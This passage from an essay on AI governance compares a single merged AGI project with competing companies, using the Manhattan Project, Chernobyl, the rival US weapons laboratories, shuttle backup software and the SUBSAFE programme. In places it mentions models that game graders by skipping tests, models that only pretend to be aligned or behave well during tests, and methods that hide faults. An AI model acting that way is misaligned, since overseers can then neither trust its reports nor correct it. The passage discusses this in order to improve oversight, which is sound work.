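A company that tells its rivals "this kind of grader rewards models for skipping tests" reveals little about its prices or plans. If it adds that it will delay its next model by three months to fix the problem, its rivals learn something commercially valuable. If the companies all agree to delay their models, they do roughly what the lawsuit of September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of doing. The law is therefore a much bigger obstacle to agreeing on a joint halt than to sharing a description of a fault.

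A merger would let everyone inside the new company talk freely, but regulators would have to allow it first. Congress could get much of the same benefit by protecting a narrow category of fault reports, or by having a government agency receive the reports and pass them on. Either would be a smaller change than the exemption AI companies have requested for a coordinated slowdown, and would also reach companies that don't intend to merge.

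### Access that an owner can lend

Most of the access that helped in these cases doesn't require a single owner. Companies can exchange incident reports without giving each other access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic let each other query their models in 2025, and they could also share the tools that worked best in Sheshadri and colleagues' study. A company could let outsiders retrain a copy of its model on the company's computers, so that they could use the British team's most useful method without receiving the weights.

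Letting outsiders examine a model's internals requires more trust, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic show that a company can give outsiders much of the access its own risk assessors have. The access they lack may matter less for detection than it seems, because today's tools for reading internals gave the AI auditor little help.

Training data and full training records are much harder to share because they are among a company's most valuable secrets. An investigator would sometimes need them from two companies at once. The engineer in the invented example would need a rival's permission to see its training records and compare its model with hers, whereas in a merged project she would need only her own employer's permission.

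A single owner would therefore help most with diagnosis, and with repairing every affected model once someone had found the cause. The case that it would speed up detection is weaker, because Anthropic already owned the records of its April break-in and Babcock & Wilcox already knew about its valves. Even for diagnosis, the engineer would benefit only if the project let her see both sets of training records, and its security staff might have good reasons to refuse.

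## Secrecy against shared knowledge

A merged project would have more reason than a separate company to stop its engineers from seeing the records that make faults easy to trace. Those are also the records a spy would most want, and a spy who got into a merged project could take everything at once.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, kept its documents in a guarded vault. After the war, the man who decided which ones to declassify got tired of walking to the vault, so he filled nine filing cabinets near his desk with copies of everything. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that, while waiting for this colleague to come back, he guessed that the combination was a mathematical constant and opened all nine cabinets with the digits of *e*.

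A merger could also improve security. Forethought points out that one project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and probably the government's best protection. But it might attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A very large project could give thieves more ways in, because some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings. Forethought thinks one project would be harder to steal from, but doesn't know whether this would outweigh thieves' stronger motive.

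Suppose each of five companies has an independent 8% chance of having a model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 34%. A merged project would reduce that chance unless it attracted enough extra attacks to push its own risk above 34%. But a theft from the merged project could expose all five companies' work, whereas a theft now would usually expose only one company's.

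The obvious way to protect a merged project's secrets is compartmentalization, or limiting each worker's knowledge to what their task requires. But this gives up some of the shared knowledge that was supposed to justify the merger. For example, if a project has ten sets of training records and each engineer can see only one, no engineer can compare any two sets.

### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

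In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). A government that modeled an AGI project on the original Manhattan Project might also copy its secrecy.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made sure that each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (from his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, as excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025). The civilian committee that oversaw uranium research from 1940 had already required strict compartmentalization, according to the US National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The Nuclear Museum explains that under Groves, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between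 sites without his permission.

Many of the scientists needed at Los Alamos had worked on other secret war research and thought that limits on what they could tell each other ruined the work. They got a compromise in which staff could talk more freely inside the laboratory but accepted tighter limits on their contact with everyone else. Limiting that contact was one reason for putting the laboratory on a remote mesa, and the Army censored the staff's mail. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, took charge of security policy himself so that officers couldn't control what the scientists told each other.

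Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed the laboratory's problems, but Los Alamos wasn't completely open. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle way between the full exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's rule. The Nuclear Museum describes the openness as an exception for the top scientists that didn't extend outside Los Alamos.

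### Green water at Oak Ridge

The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them didn't know what they were making.

Feynman says that Los Alamos kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, but the staff at Oak Ridge never got it right. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to go and watch them, but the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè went, he saw workers wheeling around a large container of green liquid, uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

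The Army had thought about this danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. But it didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium. Feynman says that in water, less than a tenth of that amount, and perhaps only a hundredth, could start a reaction that would kill people nearby. The plant had so far produced only tiny quantities, so there was still time to change the procedures.

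Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be stored in one place, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found that things were worse than Segrè had thought, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff of the Oak Ridge plant what to do without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow safety rules unless they understood them. He then said, as Oppenheimer had told him to if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman explained things that were elementary at Los Alamos but completely new to the staff at Oak Ridge. The staff set up groups to make their own calculations, and the engineers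 began to redesign the plant.

Scientists at Los Alamos understood neutrons and staff at Oak Ridge knew where the boxes were, but nobody had combined this knowledge until Segrè visited Oak Ridge. He went about a different problem, the staff's incorrect measurements of their samples, and might not have gone otherwise.

Feynman told this story years later, and to be funny, so he may have embellished some details. In another of his examples, which depends even more on luck, engineers at Oak Ridge showed him blueprints for a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. He couldn't read the blueprints and wanted to know whether a certain symbol meant a valve, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told him he had found a flaw.

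### Punching cards without knowing why

Groves's rule also applied to some people inside Los Alamos. The laboratory calculated the bomb's energy with IBM punched-card machines, and the Army had sent young men with engineering ability to run them. Nobody told the men what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months.

Feynman took over the group and said that its members had to know what they were doing. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security staff, and Feynman gave a lecture on the purpose of the work. The group then finished nine problems in three months, nine times its earlier rate. The lecture probably doesn't explain all of the speedup, since Feynman had replaced a manager who had stopped supervising anyone, and the group also learned to run several problems at once. But after the lecture, its members worked nights without supervision and invented better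 methods.

One of these was a way to correct errors. When a machine made a mistake, the group used to go back and redo the work. Then they noticed that a mistake affected only the cards near it at first and spread a little further with each cycle. So they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error. The small deck went through the machines faster than the full deck of fifty, so they could catch up with the mistake and replace the bad cards. It's hard to see how they could have thought of this without understanding the calculation.

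### Spies and careless talk

Los Alamos's openness weakened its security. Klaus Fuchs, one of Feynman's friends in the dormitory, was a Soviet spy. Feynman once borrowed Fuchs's car to visit his dying wife, and later learned that Fuchs had been using it to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

Compartments didn't stop leaks elsewhere in the project. The project had more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), which takes the figure from the project's official history. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that most of the leaks investigators uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance, not espionage. Compartments may have caused some of that ignorance, since people who don't know why a fact matters may not know to keep it secret. Nobody can tell how many leaks a more open project would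 have had.

Groves would accept a security risk if the person was useful enough. In June 1943, a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party" and proposed ways to replace or watch him. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month and called him "absolutely essential to the project". He later wrote that speed was paramount and that every security decision had to serve the completion of the bomb. Letting Segrè into Oak Ridge also served that goal, because the staff there couldn't measure the plant's product.

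### Could the bomb ignite the air?

A closed group can settle a serious question correctly. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. In the AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI, Kokotajlo recounts how they made calculations, argued about them and correctly concluded that the test was safe.

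Secrecy had cut this group off from outside critics, but its members still disagreed with each other. The group had the advantage of including many of the best physicists of the time, at least some of whom wanted criticism. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, liked to try out his ideas on Feynman, then a very junior physicist who would tell him he was crazy. Niels Bohr, perhaps the most revered physicist there, asked to see Feynman before a meeting with the senior staff because Feynman was the only one who wasn't afraid to call an idea bad.

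The physicists also had a theory they could use for their calculations. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to have equally serious arguments, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. Engineers can use the laws of physics to predict a rocket's path to the moon, he says, but they have no comparable laws for predicting a model's aims from its training. Even with good theory and decades of measurements, rockets have blown up in tests. The physicists' success is therefore weak evidence of how well a small group would judge whether a model was only pretending to be aligned. It is also a single success, and if they had been wrong, there might have been nobody left to record the mistake.

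### What Chernobyl's operators didn't know

The Soviet Union owned its nuclear plants, the offices that designed them and the body that regulated them, so it could have used lessons from one plant to protect all the others. It mostly didn't do this for the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

INSAG-7, a review of the Chernobyl accident by safety experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes two flaws in the reactor. The first was that, under some conditions, more steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. The second was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. If the rod was all the way out when it began to drop, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Because water absorbs neutrons, this briefly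 sped up the reaction there, so an emergency shutdown could make things worse at first. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 showed that a reaction speeding up in one part of the core could damage an RBMK reactor. The Chernobyl staff didn't know the nature or causes of that accident, because the organizations running the plants didn't exchange such information, but they did get a new rule. Anatoly Dyatlov, a former deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that after Leningrad the regulations required a minimum number of control rods, or their equivalent, to stay in the core. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue with fewer than 26 and had to shut the reactor down with fewer than 15.

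Staff at Chernobyl thought this rule was there to keep the power evenly spread. Dyatlov had an interest in defending the staff, but the IAEA's experts also concluded that the operators didn't know the rule's other purpose. With too few rods in the core, the steam effect became much stronger, and the remaining rods were badly placed to stop it. The operators also couldn't easily check the number, because the instruments that calculated it were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. On the night of the accident, the reactor was below the limit, as it had been for several hours the day before. Feynman had warned the colonel about this danger of giving people a safety rule without the reason for it.

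The graphite fault came to light in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. A translated letter on the enthusiast website Forgotten Chernobyl says a slightly smaller effect had appeared earlier at two of Chernobyl's own reactors, including the one that later exploded. This time the chief design engineer did inform the other RBMK plants. The chief design engineer also promised changes to the design, and the design organization said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but neither happened. According to INSAG-7, the matter was forgotten and many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, but in 1986 they occurred in almost every detail.

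INSAG-7 considers the control rods probably decisive in starting the final surge of power. It attributes the failure partly to poor communication, but also to a regulator that wasn't independent and couldn't resist the pressure to keep producing electricity. The Soviet system detected and diagnosed the graphite fault, and at least partly reported it, but failed to repair it.

After the accident, outsiders had to find the fault again. Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, and didn't mention the graphite. Some Western analysts had trouble reproducing the surge from the Soviet figures, so they looked for another cause and were apparently the first to publicly point to the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect the following year.

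Private ownership doesn't prevent this kind of failure, as Babcock & Wilcox's unheeded warning about its valves showed. But the Western analysts didn't work for the reactor's designers, and they kept investigating after officials had given their explanation.

### How many people to tell

Each person who learns a secret might leak it, but might also notice something wrong. Suppose a model has a hidden fault, and each insider has a 2% chance of catching it and a 0.1% chance of leaking something important, independently of the others. The hundredth insider raises the chance of a catch by about 0.27 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 0.09. The two-hundredth raises the chance of a catch by only 0.04 points, because somebody has probably caught the fault already, but still raises the chance of a leak by 0.08.

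The best number of insiders depends on which loss is worse.

| Harm from missing the fault | Best number of insiders | Chance of a leak | Chance that everyone misses the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the harm from a leak | About 36 | 3.5% | 48% |
| The same as a leak | About 156 | 14% | 4% |
| Ten times the harm from a leak | About 276 | 24% | 0.4% |

A project's leaders may tell too few people. Kokotajlo thinks they will exaggerate the danger of openness. If a leak and a missed fault are equally bad but the leaders think a leak is ten times worse, they will tell 36 people instead of 156, and the chance that everyone misses the fault will rise from 4% to 48%.

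The best number of insiders for equal losses falls to about 120 if there is an even chance that they all share a blind spot and so act as a single checker. Each extra person still adds to the risk of a leak but does less to help catch the fault, which the group would miss 53% of the time. Adding another such insider would raise the chance of catching it by only 0.09 percentage points, while an outsider with the same skill but unrelated blind spots would raise it by about 1.1, with the same risk of a leak. A project that can risk trusting only a few more people should therefore choose ones who think differently from its staff, though its security officers might find such people the hardest to clear.

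### Access inside AI companies

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed inside a company for three to nine months before the public heard about it. He expected companies to tighten their security, including by letting each employee know only part of the work. This was partly why he forecast that only a few dozen people would be judging the first AGI.

Anthropic's terms for METR give some idea of what a developer keeps secret. The company withholds its models' architecture and bars METR staff from sharing findings with colleagues on other projects, which creates a compartment much like Groves's. However, Anthropic wrote these terms for outsiders who may also work for its competitors, so the terms don't show how much of a colleague's work an ordinary Anthropic engineer can see.

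A merger would remove one reason for such limits, because the merged companies would no longer need to keep trade secrets from each other. The fear of foreign spies would remain and probably grow.

The project could try to hide only what a thief would want most, as Plan A would with a model's weights. An engineer doesn't need to copy the weights to notice that a grader never counts the tests. But the project would have to decide what she could see before anyone knew what the fault was. At Oak Ridge, the Army withheld facts about neutrons and water without knowing that the plant's safety depended on them.

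## Rivalry and duplication inside one programme

Supporters of a single project can argue that it could guard against shared blind spots by paying rival teams to try different methods and check each other's work. One owner would still see every model and could stop them all. The United States has designed nuclear weapons roughly this way since 1952, and NASA carried separately written backup software on the space shuttle. In the weapons programme, the internal rivals found real faults but also tended to become more alike.

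### How many approaches to pay for

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft and doesn't know which design will work best. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being easy, in which case finishing it requires another $50 million and 20 months. A hard design requires another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can test several designs at once and finish an easy one if it finds any.

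| Prototypes | Chance that all are hard | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 36% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 22% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 13% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | 8% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

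A second prototype saves more money than it costs, even if delay costs nothing, because the air force is less likely to end up with a design that is hard to develop. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

Scherer points out that the air force could also test one design and try the next only if the first turned out to be hard, an option Nelson left out. Testing up to three designs in turn costs $80.4 million on average, less than any row of the table, but takes 65.7 months. It is the best choice if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

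A single project has no competitors, so it loses less by waiting, and its managers have less reason to fund several approaches at once. Trying approaches one at a time works well when failures are obvious. But if the first alignment method only seems to work, the managers will never try the second.

The table also assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently. Scherer warns that this may not hold when one organisation runs all the trials and favours certain broad approaches. If there were an even chance that all the designs succeed or fail together, and delay cost $1 million a month, two prototypes would cost $148.4 million in total, slightly more than one would. The second prototype is therefore worth buying only if it differs enough from the first.

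A project can also combine the two strategies. In one of Scherer's calculations, each experiment has only a 1% chance of success. If the organisation must run them all in the same year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If it can hold back half of them until it sees the first results, it should plan for 174, and the chance rises to 83%. Splitting them into three or four rounds adds little more profit.

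Nelson (1959) thought in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel efforts were most clearly worthwhile when the advance was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment research seems to meet the first two conditions, and it meets the third as long as researchers can test their methods on small models. But few governments would pay for two training runs at a trillion dollars each, so a single project would probably have several safety methods but only one AGI to use them on.

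### Would competitors choose more varied approaches?

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that competition can lead companies to try fewer different things than a single project would. Opponents of a merger tend to assume that separate companies will try more.

Suppose two companies are trying to solve the same problem. If only one succeeds, it gets the whole prize, and if both succeed, they split it equally. The usual approach has a 40% chance of working and an unusual one has a 20% chance, independently of the first. If both companies take the usual approach, they succeed or fail together, and each gets 20% of the prize on average. A company that switched to the unusual approach would get only 16%, so neither switches, and the problem has a 40% chance of being solved. A planner who didn't care which team won would assign one team to each approach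 and raise the chance to 52%.

In Dasgupta and Maskin's more general model, a team that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that one will succeed when the other fails. Society benefits from this, but the team isn't rewarded for it, so it has too little incentive to move away. Dasgupta and Maskin call this conclusion tentative, and they apply it to academic researchers too.

This is probably the best theoretical argument that one project could be more varied than several companies. It depends on a planner who knows about the unusual approach and is willing to fund it even though it will probably fail. A real director may be less willing if she has built her career on the usual approach.

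### The Manhattan Project's spare methods

The Manhattan Project's leaders had enough money to back several approaches at once. According to Scherer, US officials initially supported five ways of producing material for a bomb, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. They took four of the five into production.

Officials couldn't have picked the successful methods in advance, because the ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the two favourites were gaseous diffusion, which filters uranium gas through fine barriers, and centrifuges, which spin the gas. The centrifuges proved too difficult, and officials cancelled their production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion, together with electromagnetic separation, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A project that had relied only on centrifuges would have had to start again.

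The Navy had developed thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, in its own laboratory, separately from the Manhattan Project. In 1944 Groves had a plant built at Oak Ridge to use the method, and the slightly enriched uranium the plant produced helped the other plants work faster.

Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs. One used a gun to fire one piece of bomb material into another, and the other, called implosion, used explosives to squeeze a ball of it from all sides. The laboratory originally hoped to use the gun for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium from the reactors gave off so many neutrons by itself that a gun would be too slow, and the bomb would blow itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. Implosion was fast enough, and a small group had already been working on it for a year.

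The second design rescued the plutonium half of the project, including the reactors built to supply it. Without that design, the United States would still have had the uranium bomb, but not the one it dropped on Nagasaki. In both cases, though, the failures were easy to see. Engineers could tell that the centrifuges weren't working, and Segrè's group could count neutrons. The project needed the spare methods as replacements, but it didn't need them to find the faults.

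### A second laboratory

The weapons programme later gained a rival laboratory that was supposed to notice such things. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller pressed for a second weapons laboratory because he thought Los Alamos wasn't doing enough to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned Los Alamos, resisted. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) says its resistance began to weaken when the Air Force backed the idea in late 1951. The laboratory opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952 with a staff of 123.

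Another purpose was to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots among the designers, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, now oversees the weapons laboratories.) Livermore had instructions to work on designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, and Bartman's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023) reports that Los Alamos's scientists were gleeful. A director looking for savings might well have closed the new laboratory then, but it kept its funding. Its designs began to succeed in 1955, and by 1958 it had 3,000 employees.

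Los Alamos and Livermore had the same owner, and the University of California managed both, but they were still rivals. In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, which led to much smaller warheads and some better safety systems. Los Alamos also showed that one of Livermore's best-known ideas, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, wasn't feasible.

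*Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, attributes their different approaches to essentially identical missions partly to demand from the armed forces, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and congressional support for competition. Livermore therefore had allies that didn't answer to the programme's managers, which a second team in an AGI project might lack.

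### A bomb two and a half times too big

Having a second laboratory didn't prevent the programme's worst miscalculation. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

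The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to supply the hydrogen isotope the bomb needed, and treated lithium-7, the more common kind in this fuel, as almost inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, which produced more of the isotope and a much bigger explosion than they had planned for.

A second team using a different computer program would have repeated the error if it had made the same assumption about lithium-7. Someone had to question that assumption, and Livermore wasn't in a strong position to do so, since its own device in the same series of tests produced far less energy than expected. Reviews between the laboratories were also less frequent and less formal then, because designers relied on the test explosion to show them whether they were right. Finding mistakes that way is dangerous, and a developer whose AGI might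 escape human control couldn't rely on it.

### How the laboratories review each other

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, so the laboratories now depend much more on simulations and each other. The National Academies study describes a process, set up in 2008, that lets the director of each laboratory ask a team at the other to assess the weapons he is responsible for. The team uses its own methods and computer models and reports directly to the director, so his designers can't soften its findings. He considers both its assessment and his designers' reply when he writes his annual letter on the state of the stockpile.

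The two laboratories use different simulation programs and different descriptions of how plutonium behaves under pressure. If both get similar results, they have more reason to trust them, and if they don't, they try to find out why. Bartman says that Los Alamos, Livermore and a third laboratory, Sandia, each get a third of the time on a shared supercomputer at Livermore, but the weapons designers deliberately keep their programs separate. An AGI project could similarly give rival safety teams the same chips and the same model while requiring each to write its own graders and tests. In the invented example, a second team that wrote its own grader might have counted the tests.

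The study found the laboratories' reviews healthy on the whole, but it gives examples of what insiders can miss. At Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, in-house reviews missed a mathematical error in a safety system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who hadn't worked on weapons systems, caught it. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed for some time about how much ageing plutonium mattered, until someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study it, which both laboratories adopted. In both cases the help came from someone outside the programme's usual circle, although the programme already had rival laboratories.

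The National Academies study looked for cases where reviews had failed to find a problem and found no clear examples. This is only limited reassurance, because without test explosions, a fault that both laboratories missed could stay hidden. The study also found few cases where a review had led to a major change of course. It suggests that this is because designers usually get things right and often catch their own mistakes while preparing for a review. Preparing for reviews could help an AGI project in the same way, since an engineer who knows that a rival team will read her grader's code may check it more carefully herself.

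### Twenty-seven versions of one program

NASA used a rival program on the space shuttle as a backup rather than as a check on the main program. The shuttle had five identical flight computers. Four ran the same main program and compared their results, which protected the crew if one computer broke down. But a mistake in the program would affect all four. NASA therefore had IBM write the main program and a different company, Rockwell, write a simpler one for the fifth computer. The crew could switch to this backup by pressing a button, and it could take the shuttle into orbit or bring it home.

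They never had to do so in 135 missions, so there is no record of how well the backup would have worked in an emergency. It did delay the first launch, in April 1981, by two days, because it couldn't synchronise with the main program. The main program had a timing fault with about a one in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started up. The backup revealed this fault, but the fault mattered mainly because the two programs had to work together.

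A backup like this is most useful if separately written programs fail in different situations. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in an experiment published in 1986. They gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million randomly generated test cases.

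Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about one case in a hundred. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as one would expect if their failures were independent. Eight failed together on two cases. The students hadn't copied each other, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places, though not always the same mistakes.

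The redundancy still helped. Going by the published counts, an average version failed on about 700 of the million cases, while a majority vote among three versions would have failed on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one. A government that built rival teams and assumed they were independent would therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

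These were students working on a small problem with one specification. Rival alignment teams would have more freedom, since no one can write down exactly what an aligned model should do. But the director would presumably still give them the same goal, and they would all find the same cases hard, such as a model that behaves well only during tests.

### When a second check makes people careless

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear weapons accidents and near misses, argues that adding backups can make a system more dangerous. A backup adds complexity and may fail for the same reason as the thing it protects. It can also hide a fault by making up for it. If a second team quietly caught every case of tampering that the first one missed, nobody might notice that the first team's methods had stopped working.

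People may also put in less effort when they know that someone else is checking. If two careful teams each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 9% of faults would get past both. But if each team relied on the other and began to miss 60%, 36% would get past both, which is more than the 30% that one careful team would miss. Adding a second team reduces the risk only if each team's miss rate stays below about 55%.

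Finally, managers may cancel out the extra safety by taking more risks. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets, and some managers took comfort from the second seal although they knew the first sometimes leaked. In January 1986 NASA launched in unusually cold weather, both seals in one joint failed, and the crew of seven died. An AGI project could make the same mistake if it gave a model access to more systems because two teams had approved it, even though both teams had used much the same tests.

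A project can guard against some of this by planting known faults in models, as in the auditing experiments, and measuring each team's catch rate without telling either team what the other had found. The teams would then have a reason to keep looking, and the managers would know whether the second check was adding anything.

### Keeping a rival independent

A second team needs a budget that the first team's leaders can't cut. Livermore survived its early failures because it had one, and Congress funded the reviews set up in 2008. The budget also has to be large enough for the team to build things. The National Academies study found that there had been no full competition to design a nuclear warhead since 1992, and that within about a decade the two laboratories would have no staff left with hands-on experience of designing or testing one. A team that only reviews other people's models might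 similarly become worse at finding faults in them.

The second team also needs its own leader. Oppenheimer ran both wartime bomb designs. That worked well enough when the question was whether plutonium gave off too many neutrons, but it would work less well if the director had to decide whether her favourite method was producing a model that only pretended to be aligned. A separate leader could keep the second team looking for problems even after the director had lost interest in its objections.

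Reviewers have to be free to publish their criticisms inside the project, but how they do this affects whether people listen. In a competition to design a replacement warhead, each laboratory criticised the other's design at a large meeting of officials from the Defense Department and the NNSA. The criticisms improved both designs but left lasting resentment. The National Academies study recommends letting competitors discuss and answer technical criticisms before anyone presents the results to outsiders. In the reviews set up in 2008, the findings go only to the director who asked for them, which keeps the discussion constructive. An AGI project would have to worry more about a director who didn't want to hear bad news. It could give the developers a few weeks to reply and then circulate the review to every safety team, even if the director disagreed with it.

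The hardest part of keeping rival teams inside one programme may be protecting them from a merger. Sandia once had groups in New Mexico and California that competed and reviewed each other's work. It sometimes moved work to California just to keep enough expertise there, but later combined the two groups' work in one programme. In 1996 and 1997 two teams independently examined every part of an existing warhead over several years, but the laboratories replaced this with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. Staff now move between Los Alamos and Livermore, and officials encourage the two to share programs and methods, which some observers fear will make them too similar. Each of these steps may have saved money, and none required anyone to decide against independent checks.

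An AGI project could require approval from its legislature, or from several governments if it was international, before closing or merging a rival team. Tight budgets wouldn't be the only reason to merge teams. Hastings-Woodhouse, who wants a separate team for each alignment agenda, suggests that teams could merge if one direction looked particularly promising. That would make sense if the evidence were reliable, but a method that taught models to hide their faults would also look promising, and merging would then eliminate the team most likely to notice the problem.

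## Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE: safety under one owner

The nuclear weapons programme tried to catch its mistakes by paying two laboratories to compete. The US Navy instead has one programme, SUBSAFE, meant to keep its submarines from flooding, and one office, Naval Reactors, responsible for all their reactors. Their records are probably the best historical evidence that a single owner can handle a dangerous technology safely.

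### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best guess. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked its pipes.

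Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, but only as far as they could without delaying the ship. About 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. Allowing for sampling error, it probably had at least 250. If each of 400 bad joints had only a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a deep dive, there was a 33% chance that at least one would fail.

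The inspectors had therefore found the fault in time, but the Navy let the submarine sail without fixing it. Investigators also discovered that records of earlier work on the submarine were incomplete or missing. The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the accident and issued the program's requirements that December.

### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

SUBSAFE covers only the structures and systems that keep water out of a submarine and let it recover from a flood. The Navy leaves fires, weapons and reactors to other programmes. Nancy Leveson, who describes SUBSAFE in *Engineering a Safer World*, thinks this narrow focus makes the programme's strict rules more practical and easier to accept.

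Inside the boundary, the Navy requires objective quality evidence for all work. This means a statement of fact about the quality of the work, based on an observation, measurement or test that can be verified. For a weld, it might include the inspection results and the welder's signature. Without this evidence the Navy won't certify the work, however skilled the welder was. It doesn't accept estimates of how likely a part is to fail, because usually nobody can verify them.

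Under this rule, the engineers in the invented company couldn't have relied on a test log that listed no failures. They would have needed a record showing that each test had run and its result.

Before a new submarine begins its sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence on its design, materials, construction and testing to a senior officer, who decides whether to certify it. The Navy reviews the submarine again after the trials, before allowing it to operate without restrictions. Certification must be maintained for the submarine's whole life. Anyone who later works on a system inside the SUBSAFE boundary has to record the work and sign for it, so others can check that the system is back in its certified condition.

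Three offices split authority over this work. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office audits the work and can challenge both of the others. According to Sullivan, any of the three can stop a certification until the problem is resolved. SUBSAFE is therefore a hierarchy for approvals, since all three offices must accept a certification, but a polyarchy for alarms, since any one of them can raise a problem.

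Audit teams usually have 20 to 30 members. About four-fifths come from other sites that do SUBSAFE work, so they know what to look for and can take useful ideas back to their own sites. Since 1986 the Navy has also audited its own headquarters, with help from staff in the field. When anyone finds a significant problem, headquarters must receive a first report within 24 hours, including the apparent cause and the response so far.

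### One office for every reactor

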